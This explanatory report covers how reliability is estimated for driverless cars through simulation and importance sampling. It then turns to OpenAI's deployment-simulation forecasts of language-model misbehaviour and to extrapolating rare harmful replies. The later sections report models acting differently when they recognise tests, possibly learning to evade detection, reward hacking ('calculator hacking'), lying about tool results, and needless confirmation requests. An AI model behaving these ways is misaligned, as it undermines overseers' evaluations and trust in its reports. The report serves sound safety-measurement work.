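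The evidence for fewer serious injuries is strong in the five areas combined, and in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles individually. It is weaker in Austin and insufficient in Atlanta. For less severe crashes, IIHS provides good evidence of a reduction in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but the size of the reduction in San Francisco is still uncertain. There is no result for deaths yet.

IIHS president David Harkey said the study showed that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Waymo serves more than ten cities, including Houston, Dallas and Nashville, but compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in only five metropolitan areas. The results are also averages over many releases and don't cover freeways or snow.

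## What is a simulated mile or test run worth?

Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by the time it had driven a little over 20 million on public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. It had simulated about 500 miles for every real one. By the rule of three, 10 billion real miles without a death would put the upper confidence bound on the death rate at about 1/36 of the human rate. Simulated miles don't support the same bound, because the rule assumes that each mile is an independent sample of the conditions the car will meet.

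A simulator can repeat a scenario any number of times, and every repeat adds to the total number of runs. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) ran each of the 91 cases in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* five times, and each case ended in a crash either every time or never. The repeats were a sensible check on the simulator, but the 455 runs still covered only 91 traffic situations.

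Engineers also choose scenarios because they are difficult. Waymo has a database of thousands of situations in which a car would probably have to brake or swerve urgently. A car that failed in 1% of them would fail on fewer than 1% of its trips, because most trips contain no such situation. Leaving a hazard out of the simulation can make the failure rate look too low. For example, a billion simulated miles on streets without roadworks don't show how the car behaves at a closed lane.

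### Finding faults, comparing releases and estimating rates

Engineers need only one realistic failure to find a fault. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make a simulated car crash as often as possible by controlling the eight nearest vehicles (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in. Such a crash can reveal a weakness in the software, but its frequency in the simulator doesn't show how often it would happen on real roads, because real drivers rarely work together to cause a crash.

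To compare two releases, a developer can run both on the same scenarios, so that any difference in results comes from the software, not the traffic. If the new release passes everything the old one passed and more, it doesn't matter how common each scenario is. Usually the results are mixed. Suppose the new release fixes 40 failures at unusual junctions and introduces five at ordinary motorway merges. It fails less often in the test, but if each merging scenario is 100 times as common on the road as each junction scenario, it will fail more often in use.

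Estimating a real failure rate requires knowing how often each scenario occurs and using scenarios that engineers have not already used to improve the software. Scanlon and colleagues warn that judging a system by a small set of crashes could lead developers to fit its design to that set.

### Sampling the rare event more often

Importance sampling makes it possible to test mostly difficult scenarios and still estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary use. Let $p(x)$ be the real frequency of scenario $x$ and $q(x)$ its frequency in the simulator. After $n$ runs, the estimated failure rate per run is

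$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the system failed in run $i$ and 0 if it didn't. The fraction is a weight that reduces the influence of each failure by as much as the simulator exaggerated the scenario's frequency. On average, this gives the correct rate, provided the simulator sometimes produces every scenario in which the system could really fail.

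Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one trip in a million, and engineers include this event in one simulated trip in a hundred. Each simulated trip with the child then gets a weight of one in a million divided by one in a hundred, or 1/10,000. If the engineers simulate 100,000 trips, the child appears in about 1,000 of them. If the car hits the child in 50, those failures count as 0.005 after weighting, so the failure rate is one in 20 million trips rather than one in 2,000. Simulating the event at its real frequency would take about a billion trips to produce 50 such failures.

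The margin of error from chance is about 28%, but it doesn't include any error in how often a child is assumed to run out. If that really happens once in 200,000 trips, the true failure rate is one in 4 million, five times the estimate. More runs would narrow the margin but wouldn't correct this error.

Someone therefore has to measure the frequency on real roads. Estimating it to within 20% takes about 96 sightings, or 96 million trips. Human drivers can make these trips in cars with cameras, without exposing the public to an untested system. The same measurement can serve for several releases, so this takes less driving than testing each release over that many trips. However, people may behave differently around driverless cars.

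The other 99,000 simulated trips contained no child. If the car had no failures on them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure in 33,000 trips from all other causes, about 600 times the estimated rate of hitting the child. Importance sampling has produced a precise estimate for one known hazard but only a weak bound on the rest. Engineers have to identify any other rare, dangerous hazards and sample them more often too.

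### Feng's learned traffic

Engineers can't list every dangerous sequence of manoeuvres in heavy traffic, so Feng and colleagues used a neural network to search for such sequences. They started with models of ordinary traffic that gave the probability of each manoeuvre by each vehicle, based on driving data collected at the University of Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the network could change the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle would make a hostile move, such as cutting in, while all other vehicles drove normally.

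Because the network changes the probabilities at many moments, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step:

$$\prod_{k} \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the vehicles' positions and speeds at step $k$, and $u_k$ is the surrounding traffic's manoeuvres. If a cut-in normally has a probability of one in 10,000 and the network raises it to one in ten, the weight of a run with that cut-in is divided by 1,000.

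The network was hard to train because most time steps contain nothing dangerous, and the few useful examples get lost among the rest. Feng and colleagues removed the time steps at which no manoeuvre by the surrounding vehicles would noticeably affect the risk of a crash. This left 0.7% of the time steps in their first demonstration. They proved that, in theory, training on only the remaining steps keeps the training signal correct on average and makes it less noisy.

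The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Learned traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
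| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

The validation on the short highway used 234 million tests in simulated ordinary traffic and 3.15 million in the learned traffic. The car crashed once per 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and once per 312 in the learned traffic. With the weights applied, the two sets of tests gave matching crash rates, crash types, crash severity and near-miss distributions, within the precision of the experiment.

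The experiment's precision was limited because the published rate implies only about 37 crashes in ordinary traffic. The reference figure is therefore uncertain by about a third, and the experiment could easily have missed a bias of 20%. There is still good evidence that the method reduces the number of tests by a factor of roughly a thousand, since a 20% error would barely change a factor that large.

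Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that the estimates equal, on average, the result in simulated ordinary traffic. They argue that this traffic represents real roads because its models come from real driving data, but the experiment doesn't test that argument. If the models make cut-ins half as common as they are on the road, the learned traffic will reproduce the error. The models mainly cover road layout and moving vehicles, and Feng and colleagues suggest adding weather and other conditions later.

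The largest reductions came from the test-track experiments, which involved further simplifications. A real Lincoln drove on a real road among virtual vehicles, and Feng and colleagues used simpler traffic models to keep the number of tests manageable. The car could still plan badly or brake too late, but it received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio and so could not overlook one. The experiments therefore could not include crashes caused by poor perception.

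### Failures that the simulator cannot produce

Simulation fidelity is how closely a simulated run reproduces what the system would do and meet in real use. To see how it limits a reliability claim, we can split the real failure rate into two parts:

$$\lambda = \lambda_r + \lambda_m$$

Here $\lambda_r$ is the rate of failures that the simulator can reproduce, and $\lambda_m$ is the rate of those it cannot. Even if the simulated miles match the operational profile perfectly, $n$ failure-free miles show only that $\lambda_r$ is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

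For example, 30 billion simulated miles without a fatal crash would support a bound of one in 10 billion miles on $\lambda_r$. If sun glare sometimes blinds the real cameras but never the simulated ones, and this causes one fatal crash per 500 million miles, the real rate is at least 20 times that bound. Another 300 billion simulated miles without a fatal crash would greatly lower the bound on $\lambda_r$ but would not prevent any of the crashes caused by glare.

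A developer could try to estimate the share of risk a simulator misses by checking how many past road failures it reproduces. Suppose a system has 100 failures per billion miles, and the simulator can reproduce 90 of them. The developer uses it to find and fix 99% of those 90, leaving 10.9 failures per billion miles. The simulator can reproduce only 0.9 of these, or 8%. The 90% figure from past failures would therefore greatly overstate how much of the remaining risk the simulator covers.

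Simulation can still reduce the road miles needed, because it gives an assessor reason to be more confident before the road test. In the earlier example, an assessor with 50% confidence that a fleet met its engineering goal needed 300 million road miles without a death to show that the fleet was no worse than human drivers.

Suppose the fleet must first pass a simulated test. Fleets that meet the goal always pass, and a share $s$ of the fleets that don't meet it fail. After a pass, the assessor's confidence that the fleet meets the goal is $1/(2-s)$, and the same theorem gives the road miles still needed.

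| Share of inadequate fleets the test exposes | Confidence after a pass | Road miles still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 300 million |
| 50% | 67% | 229 million |
| 80% | 83% | 136 million |
| 90% | 91% | 65 million |
| 95% | 95% | none |

If the simulated test has an 80% chance of exposing an inadequate fleet ($s$ = 80%), passing it is worth 164 million road miles, whether it took a billion simulated miles or a trillion. More simulated miles help only until the test has exposed every inadequate fleet that it can. After that, improving the simulator is worth more than running it for longer. The value of $s$ is hard to justify, yet the difference between 80% and 95% decides whether the fleet needs any road test.

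### Fatal crashes replayed in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, used simulation to study fatal crashes, which are too rare to measure on the road. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They had to exclude crashes that lacked adequate records, involved vehicles very different from Waymo's cars, or happened in places without a suitable map or on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. They then simulated how Waymo's software would have driven in the remaining 72.

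An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing who wanted the results or why. Scanlon and colleagues then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one human driver at a time. In some simulations it replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action led to the crash, and in others the responder, who had to react.

Simply replacing the original driver with the software could have avoided crashes by luck. For example, if the original driver was speeding and the software kept to the limit, it would reach the junction after the other car had gone. The researchers therefore adjusted the software's starting position so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. They also assumed that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the crash, which makes the test harder than most real situations.

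| Driver replaced | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the initiator role, the software avoided all 52 crashes without urgent braking or swerving, mostly by obeying traffic rules and staying in its lane. Many of the human drivers it replaced had run a red light, turned across oncoming traffic or drifted out of their lane. Avoiding these crashes is a real benefit, but the perfect result is less impressive because anyone who knew that the software was designed to stop at red lights could have predicted much of it.

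The 82% success rate for responders is a better measure of driving skill. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software reacted early enough not to need an emergency manoeuvre. In some of the others it had little margin, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in speed, position or sensor noise could have changed the outcome. Even if the 39 cases were a random sample of such situations, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 66% to 92%.

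The interval doesn't account for errors in the simulation itself. The researchers used one reconstruction of each crash, varying only the timing of some traffic lights. The simulation lacked most of the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the sensors' view. The simulated sensors performed as they do on average, but a crash may be most likely when they perform unusually badly.

Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) presents the result more favourably, claiming that the software avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle hit the one it was driving from behind. "Mitigated" covers very different outcomes. In one case, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, and the risk from 48% to 37%.

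The three unchanged crashes are consistent with Waymo's later road record, which shows a much smaller reduction in rear-end injury crashes than in injury crashes at intersections. This supports the simulation's general pattern but not its exact percentages, because the road data include many less serious crashes.

Replaying past human crashes can't show which crashes only the software would cause. Suppose human drivers would have 100 fatal crashes, and the software would avoid 90 of them but cause some new ones. The total would fall to 15 if it caused five new fatal crashes, but would stay at 100 if it caused 90. Replaying the original 100 crashes would show 90 avoided in both cases.

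Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because it didn't detect her underneath, and three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone. Old reports of fatal human crashes would probably not have led anyone to test for either failure. Other drivers may also misread what a driverless car is about to do, which creates situations that aren't in the old reports. Scanlon and colleagues recognise this limit and write that Waymo also uses methods such as hazard analysis, tests of hardware faults and large-scale simulated driving to look for crashes its software might cause.

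### Checking a simulator against the road

Engineers can check parts of a simulator by replaying recorded drives. Scanlon and colleagues checked whether simulated sensors performed similarly to recorded sensor data. The same approach works for braking distances or the gaps drivers leave between cars. Common events provide enough data for a precise comparison.

A simulator can match a sensor's average performance and still miss rare failures. Suppose a real sensor detects pedestrians at 60 metres on average, but in one of every 10,000 encounters it detects them only at 10 metres, too late to stop. A simulator that always uses 60 metres will match the average but never produce the resulting crash. To reproduce it, the simulator must model the full range of sensor performance and the conditions in which poor performance occurs.

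The strongest check on a simulator is to use it to predict a failure rate before release, then compare that prediction with the rate on the road. The comparison requires many real failures, which accumulate quickly for hard braking but not for deaths. A simulator that predicts hard braking well is more credible, but it could still be wrong about the unusual combinations of events that kill people.

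Generative AI may let simulators cover more situations. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model, a neural network that generates driving scenes, including images for the cars' cameras and laser scanners. One simulation starts with a real encounter with a vehicle driving the wrong way and continues with generated images. The system adapts a general model trained on a very large collection of videos, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that traditional simulators are "constrained by the on-road data they collect", while the new one can create situations that Waymo's fleet has never observed.

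This is a good reason to use generated scenes to find faults. But a situation that the fleet has never observed has no measured frequency, so engineers estimating a failure rate don't know how much weight to give a failure in it. They can take the frequency from other sources, such as police reports or weather records, but an error in that frequency has the same effect as in the example with the child.

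The generated images can also contain errors that affect the software but would not matter to a human viewer. Waymo's description of the simulation as "hyper-realistic" doesn't quantify these errors. A useful way to measure them would be to recreate recorded drives with the world model, run the same software on the real and generated sensor data, and count how often its decisions differed in ways that affected safety. If they differed in one run in 1,000, a simulated failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean little, because the simulator's errors would be 100 times as frequent as the failures.

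### What the United Nations rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Simulation is one of three sources of evidence under the rules, along with track tests and trials on real roads. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools "meet strict credibility criteria", and the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

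The rules don't set a minimum number of simulated miles for manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise found no explicit performance metrics in the draft of a companion regulation.

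This approach avoids rewarding companies for running easy scenarios billions of times, but it leaves a lot to assessors' judgement. An amendment proposed in June 2026 would give them something more definite to examine by requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In the notation above, a manufacturer would have to describe which failures belong in $\lambda_m$, but not estimate how often they occur.

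Assessors may also run their own virtual tests. Under proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests should stay within what the tools can simulate. That limit is sensible, but an assessor who uses the manufacturer's simulator will miss the same failures as the manufacturer. Track tests and road trials can reveal some of these failures before approval. The rarest will appear only in service, so the rules also require manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles in use and reporting on their performance.

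## Can replayed conversations predict how often a language model will misbehave?

The developer of a popular chatbot has millions of real conversations on record, so it doesn't have to generate test scenarios the way a driving simulator generates traffic. OpenAI replays some of its recorded conversations with a new model to estimate how often the model will misbehave after release, which ordinary safety tests can't do.

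OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of test conversations. OpenAI had chosen these conversations for their difficulty, as in its mental-health test. It estimated that 0.056% of replies in ordinary conversations broke the policy, a rate about 300 times lower.

The ratio differs between behaviours, so dividing every test result by 300 wouldn't solve the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from both difficult prompts and real use for GPT-5.4, an earlier model. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult prompts on harassment and 6.7% of those on sexual content, yet in real use it broke the sexual content policy more often. On extremism, four successive models had no failures on the difficult prompts, while the failure rate in real use rose from 0.1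 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

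Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, its failure rate in testing will be 0.11%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use will be 0.96%, about nine times the rate in testing.

A model may mention tests less often without being less aware of them. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. METR (2026), another outside evaluator, wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection.

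### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation starts with conversations that users had with an earlier model. OpenAI removes account identifiers and personal information, then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
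4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader, and count how many replies show each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the grader finds 20 cases of a behaviour in 200,000 replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The forecast needs no weighting because a random sample already contains each situation about as often as users bring it up. In the driving simulations, by contrast, engineers had to measure separately how often a child runs out from behind a van.

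Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, encouragement of emotional dependence and lying about tool use. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but calculated those for the earlier releases in retrospect.

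The paper compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used results from the difficult prompts, which exist for only nine of the behaviours. The other assumed that each behaviour's rate would be the same as under the previous model.

### Predicting which rates rise and fall

When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. In the 13 such cases where the difficult prompts also gave a prediction, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Only the simulation was right in five cases, and there were none where only the difficult prompts were right. Three of those five concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures and so predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight and the difficult prompts in nine.

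However, before release, a developer can see only which changes the simulation predicts, not which rates will actually change substantially. In the published rates for the nine behaviours with difficult prompts, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least 1.5-fold. Ten went in the predicted direction, but only seven were that large. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't reliably show how large the actual change will be.

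The simulation did worst on GPT-5.2. It predicted that all nine behaviours would become less common, but three became more common. The rate of sexual content rose by two-thirds, when the simulation had predicted it would fall by a third.

### Comparison with last month's rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold and a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Across the last three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

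The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others and usually remain so from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous release. Both methods are off by a median factor of about 1.5.

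The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
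| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would forecast more accurately than the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count, then averaged the scores over all 20 behaviours. The prediction failed, because the simulation scored better on 11 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Its large gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

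The way this test was run is another reason for caution. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts in March 2026, then improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and registered new forecasts in April. They had not yet seen the results, but the forecasts no longer came entirely from before the release. After seeing the results, they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rates look like a worse guide than they were. Before this correction, the p-value was 0.20.

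Another correction improved the forecasts from the difficult prompts. The simulation still beat them on six of nine behaviours, but the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

Assuming that a behaviour's rate will stay the same works well when the rate changes little, but it can never predict a deterioration. The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold with GPT-5.4, but for only three of the nine more stable ones.

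### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training scores its behaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later searched simulated GPT-5.1 replies for unknown kinds of misbehaviour and found calculator hacking, so running the search before release would have revealed the problem. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so this result is limited evidence of how well the search would find other kinds.

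For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 21 times as high. The problem tripled, although a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected it to nearly disappear.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r(5.4)$ be the observed rate and $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ the rate when GPT-5.4 replies in conversations taken from GPT-5.2. The forecast error is then a product of two ratios:

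$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The middle ratio measures the effect of using older conversations. The last ratio compares a model with itself, so it measures how far the replay environment differs from the live service. These errors can partly cancel each other. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore have reduced the simulated rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight.

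Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service's, which they say they have since fixed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced its rates of disallowed content with a median error of 1.2-fold. That is encouraging, but the figure doesn't cover calculator hacking or lying about tools, and the comparison tests the replay environment rather than a forecast for a new model.

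OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the observed rates. The estimated harassment rate was 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of that drop probably comes from the change in method. People can use forecasts to hold a developer to account only if the developer keeps the old measurement running long enough to check them.

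### One release with several rates

Misbehaviour rates also changed from week to week within a single release. For the typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the difference between one release and the next, although the biggest changes came with new releases. OpenAI sometimes adjusts a model's standing instructions, and users' requests change over time.

This weakens the assumption of a constant failure rate. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were checked against a two-week window that began a week after release, and even a perfect match wouldn't establish the rate three months later. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from long periods to cover more situations, but they now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts.

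### Replaying work that uses tools

A coding agent may call hundreds of tools to read files, run programs or contact other computers. If an unreleased model repeated this work on live systems, it could cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 work sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The model that invented the responses had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A GPT-5.4-based judge then compared a real continuation with a simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

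Continuations can look real and still contain too much or too little misbehaviour, especially since the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this kind of judge. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the replayed sessions as in the real ones, which is more relevant evidence. Williams and colleagues also forecast rates for GPT-5.5 but don't report how often it misbehaved after its rollout. The tool simulator has therefore reproduced a known model's rates, but no published result yet shows it correctly predicting a new model's.

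### Whose conversations, and who grades them?

The main forecasts apply only to part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, companies using OpenAI's programming interface, Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They also had no data from users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. A lawyer who uploads a contract through a business account could encounter quite different failures.

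The grader was a language model, GPT-5 Thinking. Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, the two can match even if the grader misses half of all false claims. To detect deception, the grader also relies on the reasoning that the model writes before its reply, so it may miss deception that this reasoning doesn't reveal.

Conversations also lose details when OpenAI removes personal information. OpenAI suspects that the missing details cause false alarms for fabricated facts, one of the behaviours that determined the result of the comparison with the previous rates.

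GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the figure for real ones. But this experiment replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. Before a release, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the candidate model might identify the conversation as a test because those replies don't sound like its own. The experiment could not measure this effect.

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because they have no access to ChatGPT's conversations, and most of the study's evidence comes from inside OpenAI. They can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average forecast error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. The forecasts identified the better of two OpenAI models 64% of the time.

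In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with the use of tools and agents as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. They also compared 15 models from four companies, but again used an OpenAI model as the judge.

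Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the forecasts. The closest independent work comes from Nubank, a digital bank that simulates customers to test its service agents before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, and that a batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. Nubank finds simulation useful for development decisions but still relies on live results before a wider release. Its experience is evidence that simulation can find faults, but it does not test the rates OpenAI forecast.

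### Harms too rare to appear

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their search to find it reliably after release. They assumed that the search would find anything that occurs at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in one in 35,000 conversations (0.00286%) would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour that are at least this common, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

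If each weekly ChatGPT user had one conversation, a behaviour just below this threshold would occur about 34,000 times a week. The threshold also depends on the search never missing a behaviour that appears ten times in the replayed conversations, and the case of calculator hacking alone can't confirm that.

Finding a single example of a known behaviour is easier. In its announcement, OpenAI gives the limit of its experiments as one case in 200,000 messages, but a sample of 200,000 messages would have only a 63% chance of containing a case that rare. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic reply that occurs once in ten million, although at ChatGPT's scale that reply would occur about 120 times a week.

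### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate risks too rare to show up in a test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A language model's replies are partly random, so a prompt that produces a harmless reply once may produce a harmful one on another attempt. The researchers therefore estimate the probability $p$ of a harmful reply to each prompt, rather than recording whether one reply was harmful.

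The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as the sample of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the worst prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten worst prompts in the test. If $p_n$ is the probability for the worst prompt expected among $n$, the line implies

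$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

where the fit determines $C$ and $k$. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose the fitted line gives a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply for the worst of 100 prompts, and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has moved from −6 to −4, a third closer to zero, and under the formula it moves a third of the remaining distance with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a 0.2% chance of a harmful reply, and the worst of 100,000 a 1.7% chance.

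A model can also be dangerous even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one such reply. Jones and colleagues calculate this overall risk by combining the measured probabilities with the extrapolated ones.

The main tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote the requests, 100,000 for each substance. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. In a broader set of experiments, 72% were, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have missed by much more. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the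 scores.

Confirming a one-in-a-million chance by repetition takes millions of replies to a single prompt. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used the probability the model assigned to one specific harmful sentence. That probability excludes the many other ways of wording the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with repeated replies, the method was right 75% of the time in predicting when the worst prompt would produce harmful instructions in more than half of its replies.

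The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same mix. Attackers who learn from each refusal break this assumption, as do users who find new tasks for a model. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. They think a forecast for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, and nobody has checked the straight line that far out.

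Deployment simulation could supply the realistic prompts that these experiments lacked, and OpenAI could have the new model reply many times to the riskiest ones. This would help with failures whose likelihood rises gradually across prompts. It would not help with a model that misbehaves only when a conversation contains an unusual combination of instructions, because the ten worst prompts in a sample without that combination would not reveal the failure. Testers would have to write such conversations themselves and then find out how often users produce them.

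## Does a long record without a serious incident show that an AI agent is safe?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. If a developer reports that its agent has run 10 million sessions without a serious incident, the rule of three puts the incident rate below one in 3.3 million sessions with 95% confidence. But this calculation relies on three assumptions that are doubtful for agents: that the developer would have noticed every incident, that every session gave the agent a chance to cause one, and that the sessions were independent.

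### How much does the monitoring miss?

If monitoring catches a share $d$ of incidents, a clean record of $N$ sessions is worth only as much as $dN$ sessions with perfect detection. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about

$$\frac{3}{dN}$$

For 10 million sessions and a $d$ of 50%, the bound is one incident in 1.7 million sessions, twice the bound for perfect detection. At this rate, the agent would cause six incidents on average in the 10 million sessions.

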